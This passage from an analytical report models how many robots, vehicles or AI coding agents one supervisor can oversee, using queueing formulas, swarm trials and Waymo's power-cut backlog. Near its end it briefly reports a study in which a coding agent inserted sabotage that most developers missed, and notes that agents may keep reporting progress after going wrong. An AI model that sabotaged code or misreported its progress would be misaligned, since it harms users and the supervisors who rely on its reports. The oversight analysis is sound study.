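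This success is hard to reconcile with the failure of the "Next" button. In a pilot for the video-game study, people found highlighting confusing and preferred the automatic switching. Automatic switching may have worked better in the game because the game required less planning. Each robot was in its own copy of the game, and a person could usefully correct its course for a few seconds and move on. In the timed maze, people had to remember where they had sent each robot and how long it would need to get out. Twelve robots are also harder to keep track of than eight, so people playing the game may have had more to gain from letting the system choose.

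The learned scores can at best reproduce the supervisor's own judgement, including its mistakes. They are also learned from someone supervising a small team, and Crandall and Cummings found that people with few robots interrupt them more than people with many do. Software trained on four robots might therefore send a supervisor of 12 to robots that would have managed alone. Swamy and colleagues leave the question of how people's strategy changes with team size to future work. They compared two ways of running 12 robots but did not test how large a team one person could run with the software's help.

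### One command for many robots

With all of these remedies, the supervisor still deals with one robot at a time. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues at Northrop Grumman describe a military swarm system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). They explain that the effort of giving commands grows linearly with the number of robots if the robots work independently, and can grow faster if they have to coordinate. When two robots push a box by its corners, for example, the supervisor has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

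A group command, such as telling a swarm to search a building, can take the supervisor the same time whether the swarm has ten robots or a hundred, provided that the robots divide the work among themselves. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks areas of interest on a tablet, and each robot keeps adjusting its own movements so that the time the swarm spends in each area matches the marks. The researchers tried the method with real robots in a field exercise. They expected it to spare the user from managing each robot, but had not yet tested how it affected a user with another task to do.

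Constant effort for commands does not remove the effort of helping individual robots. Suppose that group commands take *c* minutes of every hour and each robot also needs *h* minutes of individual help. The supervisor has enough time if

*c + N × h ≤ 60*.

Each example robot needs about 6 minutes of help an hour. If group commands take 20 minutes of that hour, the supervisor has time to help only six robots in the remaining 40. If each robot needed just 12 seconds of individual help an hour, the supervisor would have time for 200. Group commands allow a very large team only if the robots seldom need individual help, or if the mission can continue without the ones that fail.

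### When a swarm needs to be left alone

Group commands can also reverse the usual effect of neglect. A robot working alone tends to do worse the longer its supervisor ignores it, but a swarm may do better at first if left alone, because the robots need time to settle after each command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Neglect time is the longest that a supervisor should stay away, but with a swarm that has to settle, there is also a shortest time.

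In the experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around an open area in search of targets. When a participant gave a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. Every 2 seconds, each robot then adjusted its course to the average of its own and its neighbours' directions, until connected robots were moving the same way. A new command brought the errors back. The swarm could also split into groups, and it needed at least six robots near a target to find it.

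Participants did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions. Without a delay, they gave about 28 direction commands on average and found 19.9 targets. With the delay, they gave about 18 commands and found 16.7 targets, but the swarm stayed better connected. With the predictive display, they gave about 19 commands and found 18.9 targets, not significantly fewer than without the delay, and the swarm was again better connected.

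The researchers see the better connection as evidence for neglect benevolence, since the delay made people wait and gave the robots longer to settle. The results support part of this idea, because frequent commands did go with a looser swarm, but the people who gave them also found the most targets. To show that waiting improves mission results, a study would have to vary how long people wait without delaying the signals.

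A supervisor who leaves a swarm alone while it settles gains time for other work, but has to know how long to stay away. In the model of Perkins and colleagues, the supervisor also has to know this for individual robots. People who tend to micromanage when they have spare time could do more harm with a swarm, because each correction may disturb all the robots at once.

### Trials with more than 100 vehicles

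The largest tests of group commands come from OFFSET, a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to develop swarms of air and ground vehicles for fighting in cities. At the final exercise, in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues had one person control 174 vehicles (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots). In an earlier military project, a team of two had controlled 50 aircraft.

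A second OFFSET team, which built a similar system, hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise but ended up with 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The paper examines how to launch a large swarm from a confined area, where space limits the number of vehicles regardless of the supervisor's attention.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the workload of this second team's supervisors, whom the programme called swarm commanders. According to Oregon State University, where the researchers worked, the commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football, rather than driving individual vehicles. The supervisors reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, and in the final exercise, with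 more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors.

IEEE Spectrum reports that the supervisors were overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly demanding exercise that lasted several days. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that their estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", and that they completed their missions. This is consistent with the 3% figure, which would be a little over 5 minutes of a three-hour mission. But overload probably comes when a lot is happening at once, which is also when a vehicle is most likely to need help. So a low average is better evidence that the supervisor can keep working than that every vehicle gets timely attention.

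The trials show that a trained person can direct missions with more than 100 vehicles and have a manageable workload most of the time. That number is not directly comparable to the four to six robots in the maze experiment, where the supervisor had to choose each robot's destination and help it pick up each object. The numbers are much closer if we count the things that need separate instructions, because a swarm of 100 vehicles carrying out five plays gives its supervisor only five to manage.

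When robots need individual checks, workload again rises with their number. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one person supervising a team of robots as they explored underground spaces. The designers had planned for very little human involvement. In the field, the supervisor found that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for an object, so the designers added ways to intervene, including a joystick. The supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew, until small improvements to the interface reduced it.

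### Noticing one robot among many

A supervisor who directs a swarm as a whole may still need to notice when something happens to one member. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch 7-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to know whether the size of the previous swarm made a difference, because real swarms gain and lose members during a mission.

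People tended to rate their workload the same or lower after a small increase in swarm size, and the same or higher after a small decrease, compared with when the size had not changed. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones at once, people were less accurate than with an unchanged swarm of the same size, and when it shrank by that much they were more accurate.

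Hunt and colleagues attribute the ratings after small decreases to effort that lingers from the larger swarm. People may also have started from their last rating and adjusted it too little, which would produce the same pattern without lingering effort. The researchers expected large changes to override these patterns by causing a mental reset, and the differences in workload did shrink as the changes grew. But they had also predicted that workload would differ more from the baseline after larger changes, and this result contradicts that.

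The drop in accuracy after large increases matters more directly for fleet size. If a company moves 16 robots to a supervisor who already has eight, the supervisor may be worst at noticing a lost robot just after the change. However, the clips were very short, and participants only watched. Hunt and colleagues point out that in practice software can do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems.

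The supervisor of a large swarm has to rely on software for the monitoring. A supervisor who spent all their time inspecting 174 vehicles one by one could give each about 20 seconds an hour, compared with 6 minutes each for ten vehicles. In a large swarm, the supervisor chooses the destination and the goal, while the software assigns vehicles to streets. A vehicle that strays may get no human attention unless an alert flags it.

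## What changes when a team of supervisors shares a fleet?

In the models so far, each supervisor has a fixed set of robots, so one supervisor may sit idle while robots wait for another. A team can avoid this by pooling requests. All requests go into one queue, and each goes to whoever is free, as when a single line at a bank feeds several counters. Pooling lets each person cover more robots, as long as the robots need help at different times.

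### Why sharing a queue helps

Suppose the example robots never had to wait for help, so each needed it a tenth of the time. In a fleet of five, an average of 0.5 robots would need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In a fleet of 50, the average would be 5 and the standard deviation about 2.1. Ten times as many robots bring ten times as much work but only about three times as much fluctuation, because busy moments in one part of the fleet often coincide with quiet ones in another.

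The queueing model for one supervisor needs only one change to cover a team of *c*. Several supervisors can now work at once, so robots return to work faster when more than one has stopped:

*Pₙ₊₁ = (N − n) × r × Pₙ / m*, where *m* is the smaller of *n + 1* and *c*.

Two supervisors with five example robots each have a mean wait of 31 seconds. If they share the ten robots, it falls to 12 seconds. They could instead accept the old wait and take on more robots:

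| Supervisors sharing one queue | Largest fleet with a mean wait under 32 seconds | Robots per supervisor | Supervisors busy | Largest fleet with 95% of requests taken up within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 48% | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 67% | 13 |
| 5 | 45 | 9 | 86% | 45 |
| 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 93% | 101 |

As more supervisors share a fleet, the number of robots per supervisor rises towards ten, the figure from the fan-out formula. Sharing has an even larger effect on timely-response capacity. At the 2-minute standard, ten supervisors could handle a total of 30 robots with separate fleets, compared with 101 in a shared fleet.

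The team can handle more robots because its supervisors have less free time. With 101 robots, they would be busy 95% of the time, far above the usual 70% warning level, and the model assumes that they never tire. Sharing still helps a great deal when workload is limited. With 70 robots, the team would be busy 70% of the time, and requests would wait about 3 seconds on average. A lone supervisor with seven robots would be slightly less busy, but 18% of requests would wait more than 2 minutes.

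The calculation also assumes that anyone on the team can help any robot equally fast. Supervisors who share a queue often have to help unfamiliar robots, and Crandall and colleagues found that people took longer with robots that software had picked for them. If unfamiliarity raised the help time from 1 minute to 1.2, the number of robots per supervisor in a very large team would approach 8.5 instead of 10.

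### When many robots call together

Pooling works because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out, which can't happen when one event stops every robot. Suppose ten supervisors share 50 example robots and a power cut stops all of them. The mean wait is 1.6 minutes, and the last robot waits 4 minutes on average. Ten separate fleets of five would do almost as well, with a mean wait of 2 minutes and an average wait of 4 minutes for the last robot in each fleet.

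If an employer uses the gain from pooling to enlarge the fleet, robots wait longer for help after a power cut. On an ordinary day, a team of ten supervisors with 98 robots looks as good as a lone supervisor with five, but after a power cut its robots wait twice as long. The mean wait is 4 minutes, and the last robot waits almost 9.

If *n* robots call at once, the last of them waits about *(n − c) × IT / c* on average. To keep that below a limit *t*, the team needs

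*c ≥ n × IT / (t + IT)*.

For a 2-minute limit and 1 minute of help, that means one supervisor for every three robots that call, however large the team. The reserve must grow in proportion to the size of the burst, whereas with independent requests it grows only with the square root of the workload. You can't see the need for this reserve in records of working time. If a team of ten received a single burst of 50 requests each hour and nothing else, it would be busy for 8% of the time, but its robots would wait more than a minute and a half on average.

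Pooling does help when a problem is local. If a fault stops five robots that all belong to one supervisor, they wait 2 minutes on average, but in a shared fleet several other supervisors may be free to help. A company operating in many cities has some protection against trouble in one of them, provided its staff are free and can work on any city's vehicles.

### Staffing a very large fleet

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated how many supervisors the United States would need if every road vehicle drove itself and sometimes asked for help. The model uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. If *a* is the number of people that the requests would keep busy on average and *m* is the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

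*P(wait) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + A)*, with *A = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)*.

The formula assumes that requests are independent and come from an unlimited number of vehicles, which is a fair approximation for a fleet of millions. Goodall used 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest daytime hour and 17.7 million at the night-time peak, with each request taking 1, 5 or 10 minutes. Nobody had published how often vehicles request help, so Goodall used the rate at which test vehicles in California dropped out of automated driving. For Waymo in 2018, this was about once in 397 hours. The safety target was that the chance of a vehicle needing help while nobody was free to give it should be no higher than the chance of a human driver falling ill at the wheel. Goodall estimated the chance of illness from records of airline pilots.

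With 12-hour shifts and days off, the country would need between 4,074 and 37,538 people, depending on the length of each call. If vehicles called once an hour, it would need between 1.4 million and 14.4 million. The number of supervisors depends mostly on how often vehicles call and how long the calls last, and much less on how strict the target is. With 5-minute calls at the 397-hour rate, making the target ten million times stricter raised the number of staff by only 6.3%. Pooling is most effective at this scale because a huge team needs only a small reserve for random peaks.

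The weakest part of the estimate is its use of test-driver takeovers to set the rate at which cars call for advice. A car may call in many situations where a test driver would not have taken over, and Goodall acknowledges that future vehicles may call more often.

Goodall also tested an emergency in which a million extra vehicles take to the road at the peak hour. At night, 57% of requests would have to wait, for an average of 8 seconds. During the day, 16% would have to wait, for an average of less than a second. These results assume that each vehicle still sends requests at its usual rate, so they don't cover an event that makes many vehicles need help at once. If each of the million vehicles sent one 5-minute request at the same moment, the roughly 5,600 people on the model's day shift would need about 15 hours to answer them all.

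*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a taxi service with remote drivers and suggests that the company may do better with fewer drivers than cars. Each driver handles one car at a time, but can take over a car across town as soon as a trip ends. When demand is low, the company can cut the number of drivers considerably with little loss of service. When demand is high, having fewer drivers can even improve service, because some cars are then always idle and one of them is likely to be near the next customer. The shorter pickups save enough of the drivers' time to make up for the missing drivers. This gain depends on the position of the cars and requires no neglect time, so it doesn't carry over to a service whose staff only answer requests.

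### Two people are not simply two servers

In a queueing model, a second supervisor doubles the team's capacity. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs on a simulated search for explosives. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others also had eight mine-sweeping robots. The partners saw the same map and could type messages to each other, but nobody assigned particular robots to either partner. If they gave a robot conflicting orders, it followed the last one.

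When the task was only to find bombs, a person working alone kept an average of 3.5 robots in use, compared with 2.2 per person in a pair. Pairs found about 7 bombs in 20 minutes and individuals found 5. With both kinds of robot, pairs cleared 30.5 mines and individuals cleared 28, so the second person added only 9%. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task, because there were only five buildings to search and the remaining mines were harder to find and mattered less.

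The second person did lighten the load, as members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure. Pairs cleared more mines when one partner ran most of the mine-sweepers, with a correlation of 0.89 across the pairs. This is evidence against complete sharing, in which anyone may take any robot, but the pairs who divided the work this way may have been better organised in general.

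Whetten and colleagues then simulated two supervisors with five robots each. The two outperformed one supervisor with ten robots, even after losing 20% of their performance to communication. The model assumes that a supervisor with spare time can improve a robot that is already performing acceptably. This is plausible for a search robot that drifts off course, but not for the example robots, which either work at full performance or stop. The simulation also leaves out the fact that people with few robots tend to interrupt them unnecessarily.

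NASA researchers study the same arrangement in aviation under the name m:N, meaning that a team of *m* pilots on the ground manages *N* aircraft. By November 2024, five US companies were certified to deliver packages by drone this way in limited areas. Saephan and Sadler modelled a single pilot's radio calls for a flying-taxi service between San Jose and San Francisco in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. They took call lengths from recordings of 12 pilots in an earlier simulation and ran 1,000 simulated half-hours for each number of aircraft.

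| Aircraft | Pilot busy with radio calls | Mean wait before a call begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Under the usual guideline of keeping people busy 40% to 70% of the time, one pilot could manage six to ten aircraft. But the model includes only radio calls, so any other duty would lower that number, and it assumes the pilot switches between calls instantly.

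Saephan and Sadler mention the case of several pilots as an extension but don't calculate it. Applying the standard formula for two servers to their figures for 12 aircraft gives a mean wait of about 25 seconds when two pilots share 24 aircraft, less than half the wait when one pilot supervises 12. The real gain would be smaller, because two pilots who need the same control tower at the same time have to take turns on its frequency. NASA's working group on the subject has suggested that workload depends on the number of problems that need a person rather than on the number of aircraft itself. Pooling relies on the same idea, because only aircraft that need help add to the shared queue.

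### What companies in service disclose

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about the people who assist their driverless vehicles. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often these people step in. Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can apply the staffing models to their fleets.

The published replies show different ways of dealing with a late answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can add people, move requests to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Tesla says its two centres are in Austin and Palo Alto but doesn't say how many people work there. Its staff watch a queue of requests and connect only to vehicles that the software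 assigns. As a last resort, they can drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which probably takes longer than answering a question.

The only headcount comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet has 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Human Progress concludes that the vehicles handle the vast majority of situations on their own, and contrasts the figure with a former Chinese requirement of roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles.

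The figures partly support the conclusion. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Even if they never paused, they could average at most 106 seconds per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile, so they can't be driving the cars. But they could be answering a ten-second question almost every mile without changing the ratio of 43 to one.

The ratio also counts parked vehicles. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour including stops, 1,200 to 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or about 17 to 23 per agent. The number is presumably higher at busy times.

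The agents' workload depends on how often those cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. Suppose an agent covers 20 moving cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car requests help once an hour, the agent is busy 17% of the time. If each does so every ten minutes, the agent has no free time. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the number of requests per mile has fallen as its software has improved, but it withheld the rate as a trade secret.

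According to the letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", though an average doesn't show how many cars waited for minutes. The letter also says that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. A request from a Waymo car is therefore often less serious than one from an example robot, which can't move until it gets help.

Waymo sends each request only to an agent with the right certification, and a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Its 70 agents therefore work more like several small teams than one large pool, and each small team is less able to absorb random peaks in requests. Some agents may be free while requests they can't take pile up.

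A ratio also doesn't show whether the agents' answers are right. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, which may conflict when the queue is long.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to human agents to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to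 the congestion.

Official accounts of the scale differ. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. If the second account is right, some cars may have stopped more than once, which would make the number of cars lower.

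People had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The queue for Waymo's emergency hotline also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). San Francisco has told the state regulator that the city's own records don't capture the full effect on emergency response.

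Such a backlog forms easily. Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that evening, but as a rough calculation, 70 qualified agents taking 30 seconds per answer could give 140 answers a minute. They would need about seven minutes to clear a burst of 1,000 requests, and some cars would stand at dark junctions in the meantime. Staffing that kept delays to a few seconds on a normal day could have left hundreds of cars waiting for minutes.

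A shortage of agents was probably not the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks also failed, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that robotaxis were blocking one another, and that agents may have needed to free certain cars first. An agent who deals with one car at a time may give the right advice to a car that still can't move because another is blocking it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

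Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This is a more promising remedy than hiring for a burst of simultaneous requests. Halving the number of cars that request help halves the time needed to clear the queue, and achieving the same result by hiring would require twice as many staff on duty. SFCTA reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a new system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

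## Do the models carry over to people who supervise software agents?

A software agent is an AI system that can act on a computer, for example by editing files or running programs, unlike Waymo's remote assistance agents, who are people. One person may have several software agents working at once. A programmer might give one a bug to fix, another a feature to build and a third some tests to write, then turn to whichever one finishes or asks a question.

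The quantities in the fan-out formula have counterparts for software agents. Neglect time is how long an agent works usefully by itself, and interaction time is how long its supervisor needs to read and check the result and give the next instruction. But a robot might need a minute of help on average however long it has been running, whereas a software agent that has worked for longer has usually produced more to check.

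How many agents one person can supervise is still largely unmeasured. *Symbiotic AI* (2025) lists this as a question for designers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that researchers need to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or error. It borrows the term "span of control" from management, where the term describes the limits of one manager's authority. Other work from 2026 has measured parts of the calculation.

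### How many agents people run now

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, though one person described giving small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. The participants chose these numbers themselves, which may be higher or lower than the number a person can supervise well.

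Most of the 14 people had started a second session to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, which is the free time that fan-out measures. All of them found it an effort to keep track of their sessions. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so software agents also wait without their supervisor noticing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If a supervisor also took 45 seconds to read and answer each reply, fan-out would be two. People who run three or four agents are therefore probably giving them longer tasks than usual or letting some of them wait.

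By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users turn approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Turning approval off lets each agent run longer, so one person can run more agents, although the agents are no more capable than before. But requiring approval for every action is not reliable, because people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

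Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be. But people who no longer approve each action have few other ways to correct an agent mid-task, so they could interrupt more even while watching less closely. The logs also can't show which errors should have prompted an interruption but didn't.

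### Checking takes longer than keeping track

Long and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 16 developers had 20 minutes for each of two sets of six small programming tasks. For one set, they had a dashboard that helped them divide up the work and flagged agents that needed attention. With it, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without it, and finished 0.445 tasks a minute instead of 0.272. They were much more confident of noticing when an agent needed attention, but they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

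The experiment did not require anyone to review the code. The paper cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the median change at one software company was 61 lines long in April 2026, which would take 1.5 to 3 minutes to read. By a rough calculation, if the tasks in the experiment produced changes of that length, reading each one once would have taken 41% to 83% of a participant's time without the dashboard and 68% to 136% with it, so the slowest readers could not have kept up when using the dashboard. Like the alerts for drifting robots, the dashboard helped people find the next problem faster but did not reduce the time needed to deal with it.

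Reading time also limits the gain from agents that can work alone for longer. Suppose that an agent produces *g* lines of finished code a minute, that its supervisor checks *v* lines a minute, and that each interaction takes a further fixed time *s* to recall the task and write the next instruction. Then

*IT = s + g × NT / v*,

and however long the agent works alone, fan-out stays below *v / g + 1*. If the agent produces 4 lines a minute, the supervisor checks 30, and the fixed time is 2 minutes, the ceiling is 8.5:

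| Agent works alone for | Lines to check | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 4 minutes | 4.8 |
| 1 hour | 240 | 10 minutes | 7.0 |
| 4 hours | 960 | 34 minutes | 8.1 |
| 8 hours | 1,920 | 66 minutes | 8.3 |

When agents work 32 times as long, one person can supervise less than twice as many of them. The figures are also optimistic, because verifying code takes longer than reading it, and a long piece of work has more parts that may not fit together. If each line of the four-hour job took twice as long to check, fan-out would fall from 8.1 to 4.6. A supervisor could check the work partway through instead of waiting until the end. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a method for timing such checks and recommends making them earlier when long drafts are a burden to review.

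A supervisor can also save time by checking only the results most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed a person to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If review were the supervisor's only job, one person could cover about a third more work from the second system, so accuracy alone does not determine how many agents a person can supervise.

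### An agent can go wrong without stopping

If a robot stops when it needs help, its neglect time is easy to measure. A software agent that has misunderstood its task may keep writing code, running tests and reporting progress. If it works for an hour but goes wrong after ten minutes, its neglect time is ten minutes. With an interaction time of ten minutes, fan-out is two, but using the full hour as the neglect time would give seven. Records of how long agents run between instructions can therefore greatly overstate neglect time.

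The signs that supervisors rely on may not reveal the mistake either. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Ordinary mistakes are probably easier to find than deliberate sabotage, but developers most often missed the sabotage because they had barely reviewed the code.

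A missed mistake can come back later as extra work. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a queueing model of people who check AI drafts, the average human time per task is

*review time + (probability that an error escapes) × (average time to repair it)*.

If review takes 3 minutes and one task in ten later needs an hour of repairs, the supervisor spends an average of 9 minutes per task. If each agent works alone for 27 minutes, fan-out is four, whereas counting only review time would give ten.

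As with robots, a few very long jobs lengthen the queue. If tasks arrive at random, one every 20 minutes on average, and a person takes exactly 12 minutes to do each by hand, the mean wait is 9 minutes. If the same person checks AI drafts instead, with the figures above, the average task takes 9 minutes of attention, but the mean wait doubles to about 18 minutes.

### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

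METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

The five hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the agent may finish much sooner. If the agent takes half an hour and checking its result takes another half hour, fan-out is two. An employer who used five hours as the neglect time would get 11. At that success rate, half of the results are also wrong. If the supervisor has to do the failed tasks by hand, at five hours each, the average interaction time rises to three hours, which leaves almost no time for a second agent.

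Anthropic points out that METR tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences. In practice, Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. A longer time horizon is good evidence that people can give an agent harder tasks, but a supervisor also needs to know how soon the agent will go wrong and how long its work takes to check.

### Overload can lead to less checking instead of longer waits

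When a person supervises too many robots, some of them stand idle. A supervisor of software agents can instead keep the queue short by checking the agents' work less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is the rational response, because time spent on one draft delays every other task. A busy reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time checking the rest.

The company that He and colleagues studied shows a similar pattern. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

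| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

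The effort of understanding a change and the other demands on a reviewer's day are more likely to explain this than reading time alone. In April 2026 the average developer changed about 12,500 lines of code, which a colleague could read once in 5 to 10 hours over the month.

It is unclear whether the lighter checking did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the researchers found no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents. A limit based on reading every line would be too strict if the lighter checks were good enough, but if hidden defects are building up, the developers were already producing more than their colleagues could supervise. The study did not count agents per person, so it doesn't establish a limit in either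 case.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI repositories on GitHub, a website where developers share code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. The overall gap in review rates between AI and other pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor. He et al. likewise found that AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Both results suggest that review depends more on how much work comes from one person than on whether AI wrote it.

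### Several agents with the same fault

An ambiguous instruction can mislead several agents that run on the same model, just as a power cut can stop many robots. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of misreading an instruction, an average of 0.5 agents will misread it, whether or not their mistakes are independent. If the mistakes are independent, all five agents are wrong once in 100,000 times. If, whenever one agent misreads it, the others make the same mistake, all five are wrong once in ten times, and the supervisor has five pieces of work to correct at once. In that case, five matching answers are no better evidence than one, but finding the mistake in one agent's work shows the supervisor where to look in the others'.

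AI reviewers can have the same fault. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

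Suppose an AI reviews each task, a person also spends 3 minutes on it, and one task in ten contains an error that would take the person an hour to repair later. If the AI reviewer catches 90% of the errors, human time averages 3.6 minutes per task, and fan-out is 8.5 for agents that work alone for 27 minutes. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and catches only half of its errors, the average rises to 6 minutes and fan-out falls to 5.5.

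## What could an overloaded supervisor have prevented?

After an accident, someone will ask whether the supervisor could have prevented it. A supervisor with too many robots or software agents may have been able to prevent any one of several accidents, but not all of them.

Suppose two robots stop at the same moment. Each needs one minute of the supervisor's help and will injure someone unless it gets that help within the next minute. The supervisor knows how to help both. She can prevent either injury but not both, because by the time she has finished with one robot it is too late for the other.

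### Able to prevent each, unable to prevent all

Computer scientists state claims about ability in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in a *Technical Report* on ability and resources, explain that an agent is able to bring something about, in this logic, if it has a strategy that succeeds whatever everyone else does. The claim that the supervisor, *s*, can keep robot 1 from injuring anyone looks like this:

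*⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ○ safe₁*.

The double brackets mean "*s* has a strategy that ensures", the circle means "in the next state", which here is one minute later, and *safe₁* means that robot 1 has injured nobody. The supervisor has three options:

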